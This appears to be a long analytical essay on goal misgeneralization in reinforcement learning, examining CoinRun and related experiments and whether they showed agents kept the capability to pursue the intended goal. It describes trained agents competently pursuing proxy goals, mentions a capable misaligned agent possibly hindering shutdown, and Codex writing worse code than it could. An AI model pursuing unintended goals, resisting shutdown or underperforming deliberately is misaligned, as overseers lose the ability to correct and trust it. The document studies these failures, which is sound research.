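# How goal misgeneralization experiments in reinforcement learning verified retained capability

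## What the experiments claimed, and the terms needed to judge them

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested it on levels where the coin was elsewhere but still within reach. The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into it by accident, but often missed it and continued skilfully to the right end.

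Koch and colleagues concluded that the agent's capabilities carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. The videos confirm part of this, since the agent plainly jumps, dodges and gets to the end. The rest is harder to establish, because an agent that runs past a coin may be either indifferent or blind to it. An indifferent agent detects the coin and could reach it but does not act on it. In a blind agent, nothing in the network picks out the coin once it has left its usual place. The two would look much the same on video, but only the indifferent agent fits the claim that the ability to get the coin survived while the goal changed.

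The intended goal is what the agent was rewarded for in training, here collecting the coin. A proxy is something that coincided with the reward in training but does not at test, here the right-hand end of the level. Changed levels are test levels built to separate the proxy from the reward, and the neglected object is the rewarded object that the agent passes by on them.

### How such an agent learns

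In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, which is zero at nearly every step in a game like CoinRun. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search over possible policies for one that maximizes the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward r that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t × r, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Koch and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 90% as much as one collected now, and quicker routes score slightly higher.

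Reward shapes the network only during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training ends, the system's actions no longer depend on the criterion that selected it. The CoinRun agent receives only the screen image as input, so nothing corrects it when it runs past a coin on a changed level, and it acts on whatever it happened to learn in training.

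The networks in these experiments have two outputs, an actor and a critic, which share one image-processing network. The actor chooses the next action. The critic estimates the value of the current situation, which is the discounted reward still to come. During training, when an action turns out better than the critic had estimated, the learning algorithm (the standard proximal policy optimization) makes that action more likely. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post that accompanied the preprint, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) stress that the agent does not use the value estimate directly to choose its actions, so the actor and the critic can diverge. If the critic's estimate jumps when a coin comes into view, information about the coin has reached the critic, but the actor may not use it.

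### Levels that a program generates

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates each level of a Procgen game, varying the layout, the graphics, and where and when things appear. The agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from 15 actions. Koch and colleagues gave their network no memory and showed it one frame at a time, so the agent can detect a coin only from the current frame.

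Researchers generate levels because agents memorize fixed ones. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, the agents became competent at the first several in most games, but tests on randomly ordered levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Training on more levels narrows the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar levels, although closing it can take as many as 10,000 levels. Koch and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so memorized routes are unlikely to explain its skill.

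A level the agent has never seen may still come from the distribution it trained on. A distribution of levels is the range that a generator can produce, together with how often it produces each. Cobbe and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same distribution, so their tests measure whether an agent copes with new levels of a familiar kind. Koch and colleagues changed the generator by moving the coin, so they tested the agent on a different distribution, or "out of distribution". In ordinary CoinRun, the terrain varies but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that has learned only to run right and stay alive would do well on every level, seen or unseen. High scores on those levels are good evidence that the agent can jump and dodge, but no evidence that it can find a coin anywhere else.

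### Wrong goals and lost skills

A trained system can also stop acting competently when its surroundings change, so that it gets stuck, dies or moves at random. This is called capability misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, shows both failures in a single agent. The agent moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it is not given at the start. In training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as well as before but incurred repeated penalties by following the bot.

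The second failure was worse. Shah and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing or acts at random in this world would usually end with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent that followed the anti-expert ended with a large negative total. Koch and colleagues generalize the point. An incompetent system can cause accidents, as when a self-driving car fails to brake, but they take the damage to be bounded. A system that capably pursues the wrong objective can use its skills to reach states that are arbitrarily bad under the intended reward, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, had already suggested that with some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of a wrong objective, partly because a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down.

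This argument is about what competence makes possible, and CoinRun illustrates only part of it because the extra harm does not show up there. An agent earns nothing whether it misses the coin and reaches the end of the level or falls into a pit halfway. Low reward on the changed levels could therefore come from either failure, and someone has to look at the agent's behaviour to tell which one occurred.

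Reward misspecification occurs when designers reward the wrong thing and the system then does something unwanted that scores well. It does not explain the CoinRun failure either, because the agent was correctly rewarded only for getting the coin. But throughout training, getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other.

### Where the distinction came from

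The idea predates the experiments. Hubinger and colleagues described learned systems that search internally for actions that score well on an objective of their own. They warned that outside its training distribution such a system might competently achieve the wrong thing: "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." In their hypothetical example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and then faces mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It may reliably find the blue door, or it may navigate just as reliably to the red objects. The example raises the same difficulty as CoinRun, because an agent that has never met a blue door might go to red objects only because it does not recognize the blue door as one.

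Mikulik's note came out of the same collaboration a couple of months later. He proposed that robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working in new conditions, has two dimensions, roughly capability and alignment. One can measure ordinary robustness by comparing scores on and off the training distribution, but he saw no obvious way yet to measure the two dimensions separately. A commenter, William_S, suggested measuring capability by inferring from the agent's behaviour what reward it seems to pursue, training a new system until it does equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps. This would measure only the agent's skill at whatever it pursues, which in CoinRun is reaching the end of the level, whether or not it collects the coin.

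The 2021 preprint presented what its authors believed were the first empirical demonstrations of "objective robustness failures", a term they took from Hubinger. The CoinRun case persuaded informed readers quickly. Commenting on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Rohin Shah of DeepMind found it particularly clear that the capabilities were robust and the objective was not. Jacob Hilton, one of the creators of Procgen, had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, though he had questions about the authors' attempts to interpret the network. Hilton's claim is narrower than Shah's because it concerns which description fits the behaviour, and a reader can accept it without believing that the agent could have gone for the coin.

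A revised version of the preprint appeared in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Langosco as first author. The group had adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. DeepMind's own paper, released the same year, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added to the definition a requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

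Koch and colleagues described the first four of the nine cases in the table, and Shah and colleagues described the other five. Some cases involve a way of behaving more than an object. For Gopher, a large language model, worked examples in a prompt took the place of reward.

| System | Rewarded object or behaviour | What the agent pursued |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin | The right-hand end of the level |
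| Maze with cheese | The cheese | The top right-hand corner |
| Maze with a gem | A yellow gem | A yellow star, over a red gem |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys |
| Monster Gridworld | Collecting apples and avoiding monsters | Apples and shields |
| Tree Gridworld | Chopping trees sustainably | Chopping trees as fast as possible |
| Arithmetic with Gopher | Computing an answer with as few questions as possible | Asking at least one question first |
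| Spheres with a partner bot | Visiting the spheres in the right order | Following the partner |
| InstructGPT, a language model | Helpful, truthful and harmless answers | Informative answers, even harmful ones |

Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. The people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers during training. If they did, the model generalized as it was trained to.

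CoinRun is still the standard example of goal misgeneralization. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2025 case against building superintelligent agents, call it "a well-known toy example" and give the usual summary, that the agent learned to go to the end of the level instead of learning to collect the coin. They infer the goal from the behaviour without asking what the agent could detect. Work on remedies has been more careful on this point. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which still uses keys and chests as a test case, includes a check that low reward comes mainly from pursuit of a proxy and not from incapable behaviour. The check measures how the agent performs on levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for the same behaviour, and how well it does by the proxy's own standard.

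## Deciding which abilities must be shown before the goal is blamed

An agent that still does well by the proxy's standard has kept some of its abilities, but the two definitions from 2022 differ on whether these are enough to blame the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) requires an agent to behave as if it had a goal while earning little reward. Shah and colleagues also require it to be capable of achieving the intended goal on the changed levels, so a blind agent, which meets the first definition, may not meet theirs.

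### Goal-directed behaviour that earns little reward

Langosco and colleagues use R for the intended objective, which is the reward function the agent was trained on. R scores each step by the current state, the action and the resulting state. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized earns little reward under R because it appears to optimize a different reward function, R′. In CoinRun, R rewards getting the coin, and R′ might reward getting as far right as possible.

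To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's trajectory, τ, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Perhaps something that pursues a goal produced τ. In this framework the word "agent" covers only such goal-directed systems. Or perhaps a "device" produced it, meaning a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions and whose description mentions no goal. An observer does not know in advance which goal or which rule to consider, so each explanation is a mixture, a weighted average over many candidates:

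p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

In the agent mixture, η_agt(R) is the prior, the weight the observer gives to reward function R before seeing the trajectory τ, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The sum runs over all candidate reward functions. The device mixture has the same form, with η_dev(d) as the prior weight of device d and p_dev(τ | d) as the probability that d would produce τ.

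Under Definition 2.1 of the paper, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ), on average over the trajectories τ it produces in the new environment. One can also guess which reward function R the policy is pursuing, since the probability of each R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R).

The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path better than the assumption that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that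 proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A system can therefore count as an agent without planning ahead or representing a goal.

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior weight, so Bayes' rule yields

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

They call this probability subjective because it depends on the observer's priors, on which goals and devices the observer considers, and on how well the observer expects agents to pursue their goals. In their experiments, an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so an agent that makes occasional mistakes can still look goal-directed.

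### The gridworld validation

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld with four possible moves: up, down, left and right. Every accessible square was a candidate goal, with equal prior weight. The devices chose each move based on whether the cell directly ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. One device from the 2018 paper keeps going until it meets a wall and then turns, so it follows the walls around.

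Orseau ran the experiment, which Langosco and David Krueger had specified. It used no trained network. The researchers fixed a usual start square and a usual goal square and generated four types of trajectory by rule. The table gives each rule with the published values. A smaller −log p means the trajectory is more probable under the mixture.

| Trajectory | Position of the goal | Rule for the path | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | P(agent) |
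|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Usual square | Shortest route from a random start to the usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Random square | Shortest route from a random start to the usual square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Usual square | Random moves for 50 steps from a random start, unless the path meets the one memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
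| Robust | Random square | Shortest route from a random start to the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the goal misgeneralization trajectory, the two logarithms differ by 15.9. If they are natural logarithms, the trajectory is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. With equal priors, P(agent) is then 8,000,000 / 8,000,001, consistent with the published 0.9999. The ratio is so large because a single goal, one square out of at most 400, explains every move on a shortest route, while a device that responds only to the cell ahead cannot account for a turn in open space.

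For the capability failure, the difference is 3 against the agent mixture. The ratio is e^−3, or about 0.05, so P(agent) is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.047. The published figure of 0.0674 would need a difference of about 2.6, and the rounding of 72 and 69 to whole numbers can explain this gap. Fifty random choices among four moves have a probability of 4^−50, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3. Neither mixture therefore explains this trajectory better than chance, and the agent mixture does slightly worse.

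The formulas thus distinguish short, purposeful routes from near-random wandering, which an observer could also do by watching, but they do not distinguish goal misgeneralization from success. The robust trajectory also scores 0.9999, and only its high reward prevents it from meeting the definition of goal misgeneralization.

The in-distribution and goal misgeneralization trajectories follow the same rule, which matters more for the question of retained capability. In both cases, the path runs from a random start to the usual square, regardless of where the goal now is. Langosco and colleagues designed the goal misgeneralization trajectory to match the behavior of their trained maze agents, but a network that could not detect the moved goal would take the same path as one that detected it and went past. The definition uses only the trajectory as evidence, so it cannot distinguish between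 these networks.

No one computed the mixtures for CoinRun either. Krueger proposed the definition after the original preprint, when the CoinRun results were already public. The paper acknowledges that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. People judged the trained agents to be goal-directed by watching them and proposing a goal that fit their behavior.

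The other condition in Definition 2.1, low reward, is even less precise. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that the definition formalizes goal-directedness but leaves "low" undefined. They add that Shah and colleagues set no reference value either, although two of Shah and colleagues' examples include a random policy's score for comparison. Without a reference value, an agent that earns half of the best possible reward does badly compared with an optimal policy but may do well compared with a random one. Even in CoinRun, where the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives none, an agent that ignores coins will hit some by accident, so researchers have to decide how many to expect by chance.

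### Capability for the intended goal

Shah and colleagues add the missing condition but admit that it is hard to state, because a neural network has no list of its capabilities. Their provisional rule is that a model is capable of a task in some setting if it can be "quickly tuned" to do the task well there, with speed judged against learning the task from scratch. Tuning could mean changing a language model's prompt, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a little data.

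They call behaviour consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs in a test setting when the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. If the model lacks those capabilities, they call it a capability generalization failure. Like the agents-and-devices test, the definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

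They then give three desiderata that their own examples meet:

- P1, misgeneralization: training should make the model behave well in the training setting, and the model should then behave badly in the deployment setting with no further training.
- P2, robust capabilities: however badly the model behaves in deployment, an observer should be able to see that some clear capabilities have survived.
- P3, attributable goal: the model's behaviour in deployment should come close to the best possible score on some task, and that task must be "non-trivial".

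P2 is weaker than the DeepMind definition because it requires some visible capabilities, but not necessarily the ones needed for the intended goal. The CoinRun agent's jumping and dodging would satisfy P2 whether or not the agent could detect a coin. An example can therefore meet all three desiderata without anyone having tested the condition that distinguishes the DeepMind definition.

The quick-tuning rule goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a study of Codex, a language model that writes programs. The researchers wanted to distinguish a misaligned model from one that is merely unable to do better. Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, and the gap grew with the size of the model. They gave two ways to show that a model is capable of a task. One is to get the model to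 do the task by prompting it, fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, or altering its internals, as long as the technique draws out a latent capability and does not add a new one. The other is to find another task that the model can do and that requires the same capability.

That indirect method works well for showing that an agent can jump in CoinRun, since it cannot cross these levels without getting past obstacles. The method does not show that the agent can detect the coin, because the agent can succeed on the training levels without doing so.

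Chen and colleagues also set a requirement that nearly rules out blindness. A model that does the wrong thing counts as misaligned only if it could have done the right thing and can tell apart the situations that call for each. Shah and colleagues did not carry this over as a separate condition. Their definition covers the ability to find the coin only through the requirement that quick tuning can bring it out.

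### Re-weighting a feature and adding one

Shah and colleagues illustrate what quick tuning is meant to capture with an imagined assistant that has no neural network and learns to book flights by watching a user, Alice. It scores each flight by adding up three weighted features (cost, number of stops, and whether any part is at night) and picks the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flying, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, as though she liked expensive flights at night.

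The mistake does not show in the training choices. In one, Alice takes a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4. Under her own weights, the first flight scores −7 − 3 = −10 and the second scores −4 − 5 − 3 = −12. Under the learned weights, they score 7 + 2 = 9 and 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. The non-stop flight scores higher under both sets of weights. When other flights come up at test, the assistant books the one Alice would like least.

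To decide what this assistant is capable of, the researchers assume that quick tuning means changing the three weights directly. Setting them to −1, −5 and −3 produces the intended choices, so the assistant is capable of the intended goal and its failure is goal misgeneralization. It is also capable of choosing the most expensive flight, with weights of 1, 0 and 0. But it is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature that records them and so no setting of the weights produces that choice.

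An indifferent CoinRun agent is like an assistant that has a coin feature but gives it a weight near zero, while a blind agent has no coin feature. But a trained network does not keep a fixed set of features separate from their weights. Fine-tuning can change both together, and it can build a new coin detector as easily as it puts an old one to use. The speed of fine-tuning therefore has to serve as a proxy for the difference between the two agents, and the rule sets no threshold for how fast it must be.

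Comparing a retrained CoinRun agent with a network trained from scratch also favors the conclusion that the agent could already detect coins. The agent can already run, jump and dodge, which a new network would have to learn before it could collect coins in awkward places. The agent could therefore learn to collect coins sooner even if it couldn't detect them at first. A retraining experiment would be more informative if the comparison network had the same movement skills but had never been trained with visible coins.

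### How a blind agent fares

A CoinRun agent that could not see the coin would run to the right, survive the obstacles and usually miss the coin. Its reward is low, and the goal "get to the right-hand end" presumably explains its path better than treating it as a simple device does, so it satisfies Definition 2.1. Langosco and colleagues also call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization when they introduce the idea. They write that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" when it is elsewhere and might competently go to the wrong position.

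Under the DeepMind definition, the same agent counts as a case of goal misgeneralization only if it can quickly learn to collect the coin. If it cannot, the failure is one of capability. Short summaries of the experiment tend to hide this difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the agent "ignored the coin", which most readers will take to mean that it saw the coin and passed it by.

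A more recent definition admits the blind agent even more easily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent's policies to be optimal for the training objective on the training distributions. On the new distributions, they must be "very suboptimal" for the intended utility function (a numerical measure of outcomes) and optimal for some other one. The definition does not require the agent to perceive the neglected object. Taken literally, it does not even exclude an agent that gets stuck, because every policy is optimal for a utility function that gives all outcomes the same value. DeepMind's requirement that the task be "non-trivial" rules out such a utility function. In discussing beliefs, Friedl and colleagues assume that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes. If the coin's position counts as something the agent observes,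 this assumption excludes the blind agent.

There is a good case for the lenient definition. The warning that a capable system with the wrong objective could do more damage than an incompetent one depends on the system's skill at pursuing that objective. An agent that does this efficiently is no safer if it can't perceive the intended goal, so Definition 2.1 picks out the systems relevant to this warning.

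It is less suited to finding the cause of the failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a system that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. If the transition model is faulty, the system acts incompetently, and improving that model should help. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the transition model can make things worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding the reward function.

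An agent's failure to perceive the coin does not fit on either side of that line. PlaNet, a planning agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, has a third learned model, which estimates the current state from past observations and actions. If that estimate leaves out the coin, the reward model cannot assign value to it, however well it learned from everything else. The system would then plan well for a goal that omits the coin, and its behavior would make it seem to have the wrong goal. Better perception might fix this system but would not help one that perceives the coin and is indifferent to it. The CoinRun network has no separate models to inspect, so evidence about perception has to come from experiments on the network as a whole or on its internal activity.

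### Four abilities behind "retained capability"

"Retained capability" can refer to at least four abilities, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Skills that both goals require are enough to support the claim that an agent competently pursues something else. The claim that it could still have pursued the neglected object also requires evidence that it can detect the object and use it to guide its actions. The DeepMind definition instead requires that the agent can be quickly tuned to perform the task.

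Shared skill on the changed levels means the abilities that both the proxy and the intended goal require, such as getting over obstacles in CoinRun or finding a way through a maze. Experimenters have to check it on those levels because moving an object could disrupt an agent that coped well before. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 paper on remedies, measured how well agents did by the proxy's standard and infers that they keep enough capability "to pursue the proxy goal". In its two cheese tasks, every training method also earned high returns on levels where the proxy and the intended goal agree, but an agent that follows the proxy can do well on such levels without detecting the cheese.

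An agent can detect the object if something in its network responds to whether the object is there, and to where it is, when the object is away from its usual place. A blind agent lacks this ability even if the coin appears in its input pixels. A response to a coin beside the end wall does not show detection, because the network may be responding to the wall or to the two together.

An agent can detect an object and still be unable to steer by it. In CoinRun, information about the coin could reach the critic even though the actor has not learned to use it to move towards the coin. That agent would differ from an indifferent one, which can steer by the coin but does not do so on the changed levels. Since neither agent goes to the coin on those levels, evidence of ability has to come from elsewhere, such as a situation in which the agent does head for the object, or a change to the network's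 internal activity that sends it there.

Whether a network can be quickly tuned to the intended goal depends on what a little more training would produce, while the other three abilities concern the network as it is. A network that already responds to round yellow shapes might learn to collect coins after brief training, although nothing in it singled out coins before. Retraining might be slow even for a network that detects coins well if its habits rarely take it near one, because it would seldom receive the reward it needs to learn from.

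## Checking skill on the changed levels in CoinRun

Shared skill is the easiest of these abilities to check because an agent that has lost it visibly falls into chasms or runs into saws.

### From training to the moved coin

According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a level in the original game ends when the agent touches the coin, dies on an obstacle or has used 1,000 steps. Koch and colleagues used training levels in which the coin stood next to a wall.

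Their network has no memory, which makes the game harder because the network sees only a still frame and cannot work out speeds by comparing it with the previous one. An earlier release of CoinRun painted velocity information onto the image. The version in the Procgen suite does not, and the package's documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, says that this makes the game "significantly more difficult".

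On the published settings, each round of training began with four workers each running 64 copies of the game for 256 steps, or 65,536 steps in total. The learning algorithm then went through this experience three times, adjusting the network. At that rate, 200 million steps take about 3,050 rounds. The whole run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

Koch and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels. OpenAI had earlier trained agents on up to 16,000 levels and found that even the agents trained on the most levels did better on familiar levels than on new ones. If episodes averaged about 100 steps, as they did in OpenAI's training, Koch and colleagues' agent played about two million episodes, or about 20 per level.

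Koch and colleagues describe only one change to the test levels, the coin's new position, so the jumping and dodging should have been no harder than before.

An agent that reaches the right-hand wall without the coin stays in the level until the episode "eventually times out" with no reward, as Shah and colleagues note on the page of videos that accompanies their replication of the experiment. If the agent needs about 100 steps to cross the level, and the limit is still 1,000, it spends about 900 steps at the far end with the coin behind it. Going back would be worthwhile, because with the discount factor that Koch and colleagues used, a coin 200 steps away is worth 0.999^200, or about 82%, of a coin within reach.

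If an agent without memory passes the coin and doesn't go back, that is very weak evidence that it is indifferent to the coin. Once the coin is out of view, nothing in the network's input or internal state records that there was one. OpenAI had the same problem with CoinRun-Platforms, a variant in which several coins are scattered across the level and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. OpenAI gave its agents a memory for that variant because they needed one to do well. Shah and colleagues' agent did have a memory, so its failure to go back is somewhat stronger evidence of indifference, although its training never rewarded turning round.

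### Counting deaths and missed coins

The videos are good evidence that the agent kept its skill on the changed levels. Shah and colleagues write that it "visibly retains capabilities like dodging monsters and obstacles" there. They label the clips on their main page as cherry-picked, but a companion page, *coinrun videos*, has the same description above randomly selected runs.

In a footnote to their post, jbkjr and Langosco report that they also tried a third network, a CoinRun model that Jacob Hilton and others had published earlier. It too ran past the coin to the end of the level unless it hit the coin by accident. Hilton pointed out in the comments that this model was trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the changed levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the top left of the image. The model kept its skill despite both changes, so moving the coin alone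 is unlikely to impair an agent's skill much.

Videos do not show how often the agent fails, which requires counts. Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. In a "failure of capability", the agent dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In the other kind, called a failure of objective in the preprint and goal misgeneralization in the 2022 revision, the agent misses the coin but reaches the end.

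The two versions of the paper differ on which levels the researchers used to count each outcome. The preprint introduces both outcomes right after saying that the researchers deployed their agents on levels with randomly placed coins, which suggests that both counts come from these changed levels. In the revision, the researchers say they measured capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on the changed ones.

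That detail weakens the counts as evidence of retained skill. The failure rate on the training levels measures how often the agent dies or gets stuck when everything is in its usual place. This is a useful baseline, but showing that the agent does about as well after the coin has moved also requires the failure rate on the changed levels. The two published rates cannot be added together, since they describe different sets of levels. If an agent misses the coin and reaches the end on, say, 60% of the changed levels, it could have collected the coin on almost all of the other 40% or died on many of them.

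The choice of test levels also affects how to interpret the rise in capability failures among agents that had trained with some randomly placed coins. Commenting on the post, adamShimi asked why this rise occurred and suggested that a few such coins might teach an agent that running right is not enough before it is competent to do anything better. But if the researchers tested each agent on its own training levels, the agents did not all face the same levels, and the rise may reflect differences between the levels as much as differences between the agents.

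A full count on the changed levels would sort every episode into one of four outcomes: the agent gets the coin, reaches the end without it, dies, or gets stuck. The most useful comparison would be between two runs on each layout, one with the coin at the end and one with it moved. If the agent died or got stuck about as often in both sets of runs, it would have retained the shared skill. If it did so much more often with the coin moved, part of the low reward would come from capability misgeneralization.

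Even then, raw death rates would overstate the agent's skill, because touching a coin in its path ends the level before the agent reaches the remaining obstacles. Its death rate could therefore fall on the changed levels without any gain in skill, or stay the same while its skill got worse. Researchers could avoid this by counting deaths per obstacle reached, or by comparing only the stretch of each level before the moved coin.

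I would be surprised if such a count overturned the result.

The randomly selected videos and Hilton's model both suggest that the agent kept its skill in CoinRun, and moving the coin changes only a small part of the image. But the evidence for retained skill depends on people watching the agent play, and the published counts add less to that evidence than they seem to.

### What a real loss of skill looks like

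In the slides for their ICML talk, Langosco and colleagues show a deliberate capability failure alongside the goal misgeneralization. They corrupted the agent's observations by changing the image contrast, and they present the result as a case in which the agent's capabilities fail to transfer. The agent fails because the network receives a picture unlike any it trained on, not because of the coin's position.

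The demonstration gives observers an example of failure to compare with the moved-coin videos, where an agent that runs smoothly to the end is clearly not failing in this way. It also shows that the agent's skill depends on what it sees and can break, so it is informative that the skill survives on the changed levels.

However, it does not show what a narrower loss of capability would look like. Changing the contrast alters the whole image, including the saws, enemies, ground and coin. Moving the coin could remove only the network's response to the coin and leave its response to obstacles intact.

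### Which proxy the agent followed

Koch and colleagues described the proxy in two ways: to "reach the far right end of the level" and to move as far right as possible. On an ordinary level, the agent behaves the same way under either description, because the wall stops it at the end.

In a test described in the 2022 revision, the researchers made the end wall permeable to distinguish between an agent trying to reach the wall and one trying to move right. The first might be expected to stop at the wall, while the second would keep going. The agent passed through the wall in all 114 cases, which favours "move right" as a description of the actor's behaviour, even though the critic's estimates rise sharply as the agent nears the wall.

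The result is very consistent, but it leaves some doubt about the goal. In training, the coin was next to the wall and collecting it ended the level, so the agent was almost never at the wall with nothing left to collect. An agent that had learned to head for the wall would never have needed to learn to stop there, and it might keep pressing right out of habit.

The test examines which of two proxies the agent follows. An agent that can't detect the coin would go through the wall, and so would one that detects the coin but is indifferent to it, so 114 successes out of 114 don't show whether the network detects a coin.

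### Hiding the coin

The invisible-object test measures how many coins an agent collects by accident. Researchers hide the coin from the network's input but leave it in the game, where touching it still counts as collecting it. If the agent collects more coins when they are visible, seeing them must affect what it does.

In the 2022 revision of their paper, Koch and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than would a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Shah and colleagues, however, found that the same agents earned nearly identical average reward with the coin visible and with it hidden. They took this to suggest that the agent hits coins at random on its way to the end and does not navigate towards them.

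| | Koch and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Proximal policy optimization | V-MPO |
| Memory | None | A recurrent layer of 256 units, which carries information from frame to frame |
| Training levels | 100,000 | About 100 million |
| Position of the moved coin | A random accessible place | A random horizontal position, where the coin drops until it lands on something solid |
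| What they compared | How often the agent misses the coin | Average reward |
| Result | Fewer misses than a policy that treats the coin as invisible | Nearly the same reward with the coin hidden |

Shah and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs with different random seeds and evaluated the best-performing version of the network from each run on 1,000 episodes. The coin is worth 10 and nothing else earns reward, so an average reward of 3 means the agent got the coin in 30% of episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error of such a percentage is at most about 1.6 points. The test could therefore miss a slight effect of seeing the coin, but a large one would have shown up.

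The networks may really have differed. A network without memory chooses each action from the current frame alone, so a coin in that frame might influence it more than a network that also uses information from earlier frames. Averaging over ten runs would also shrink an effect that appeared in only one or two of them. Neither group varied memory, algorithm and number of levels one at a time, so we can't tell which of these mattered, if any did.

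The placement of the coin could also reduce any difference between visible and hidden coins, because seeing a coin can raise the number collected only on levels where the agent would otherwise have missed it. A coin that drops onto the ground may lie in the path of an agent running right, which would collect it either way. Shah and colleagues also chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length. When the range ran from 0% to 100%, about one position in eleven was the usual place at the end, where the agent would get the coin anyway.

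Another possible explanation is that the groups measured different things. Koch and colleagues count an episode as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin and then reaches the end. If a visible coin made the agent die or get stuck more often, this count would fall even if the agent collected no more coins. Average reward does not have this problem, because it rises only when the agent gets the coin. Counting deaths on the changed levels would show whether the rate of misses was lower because the agent collected more coins or because it had more accidents.

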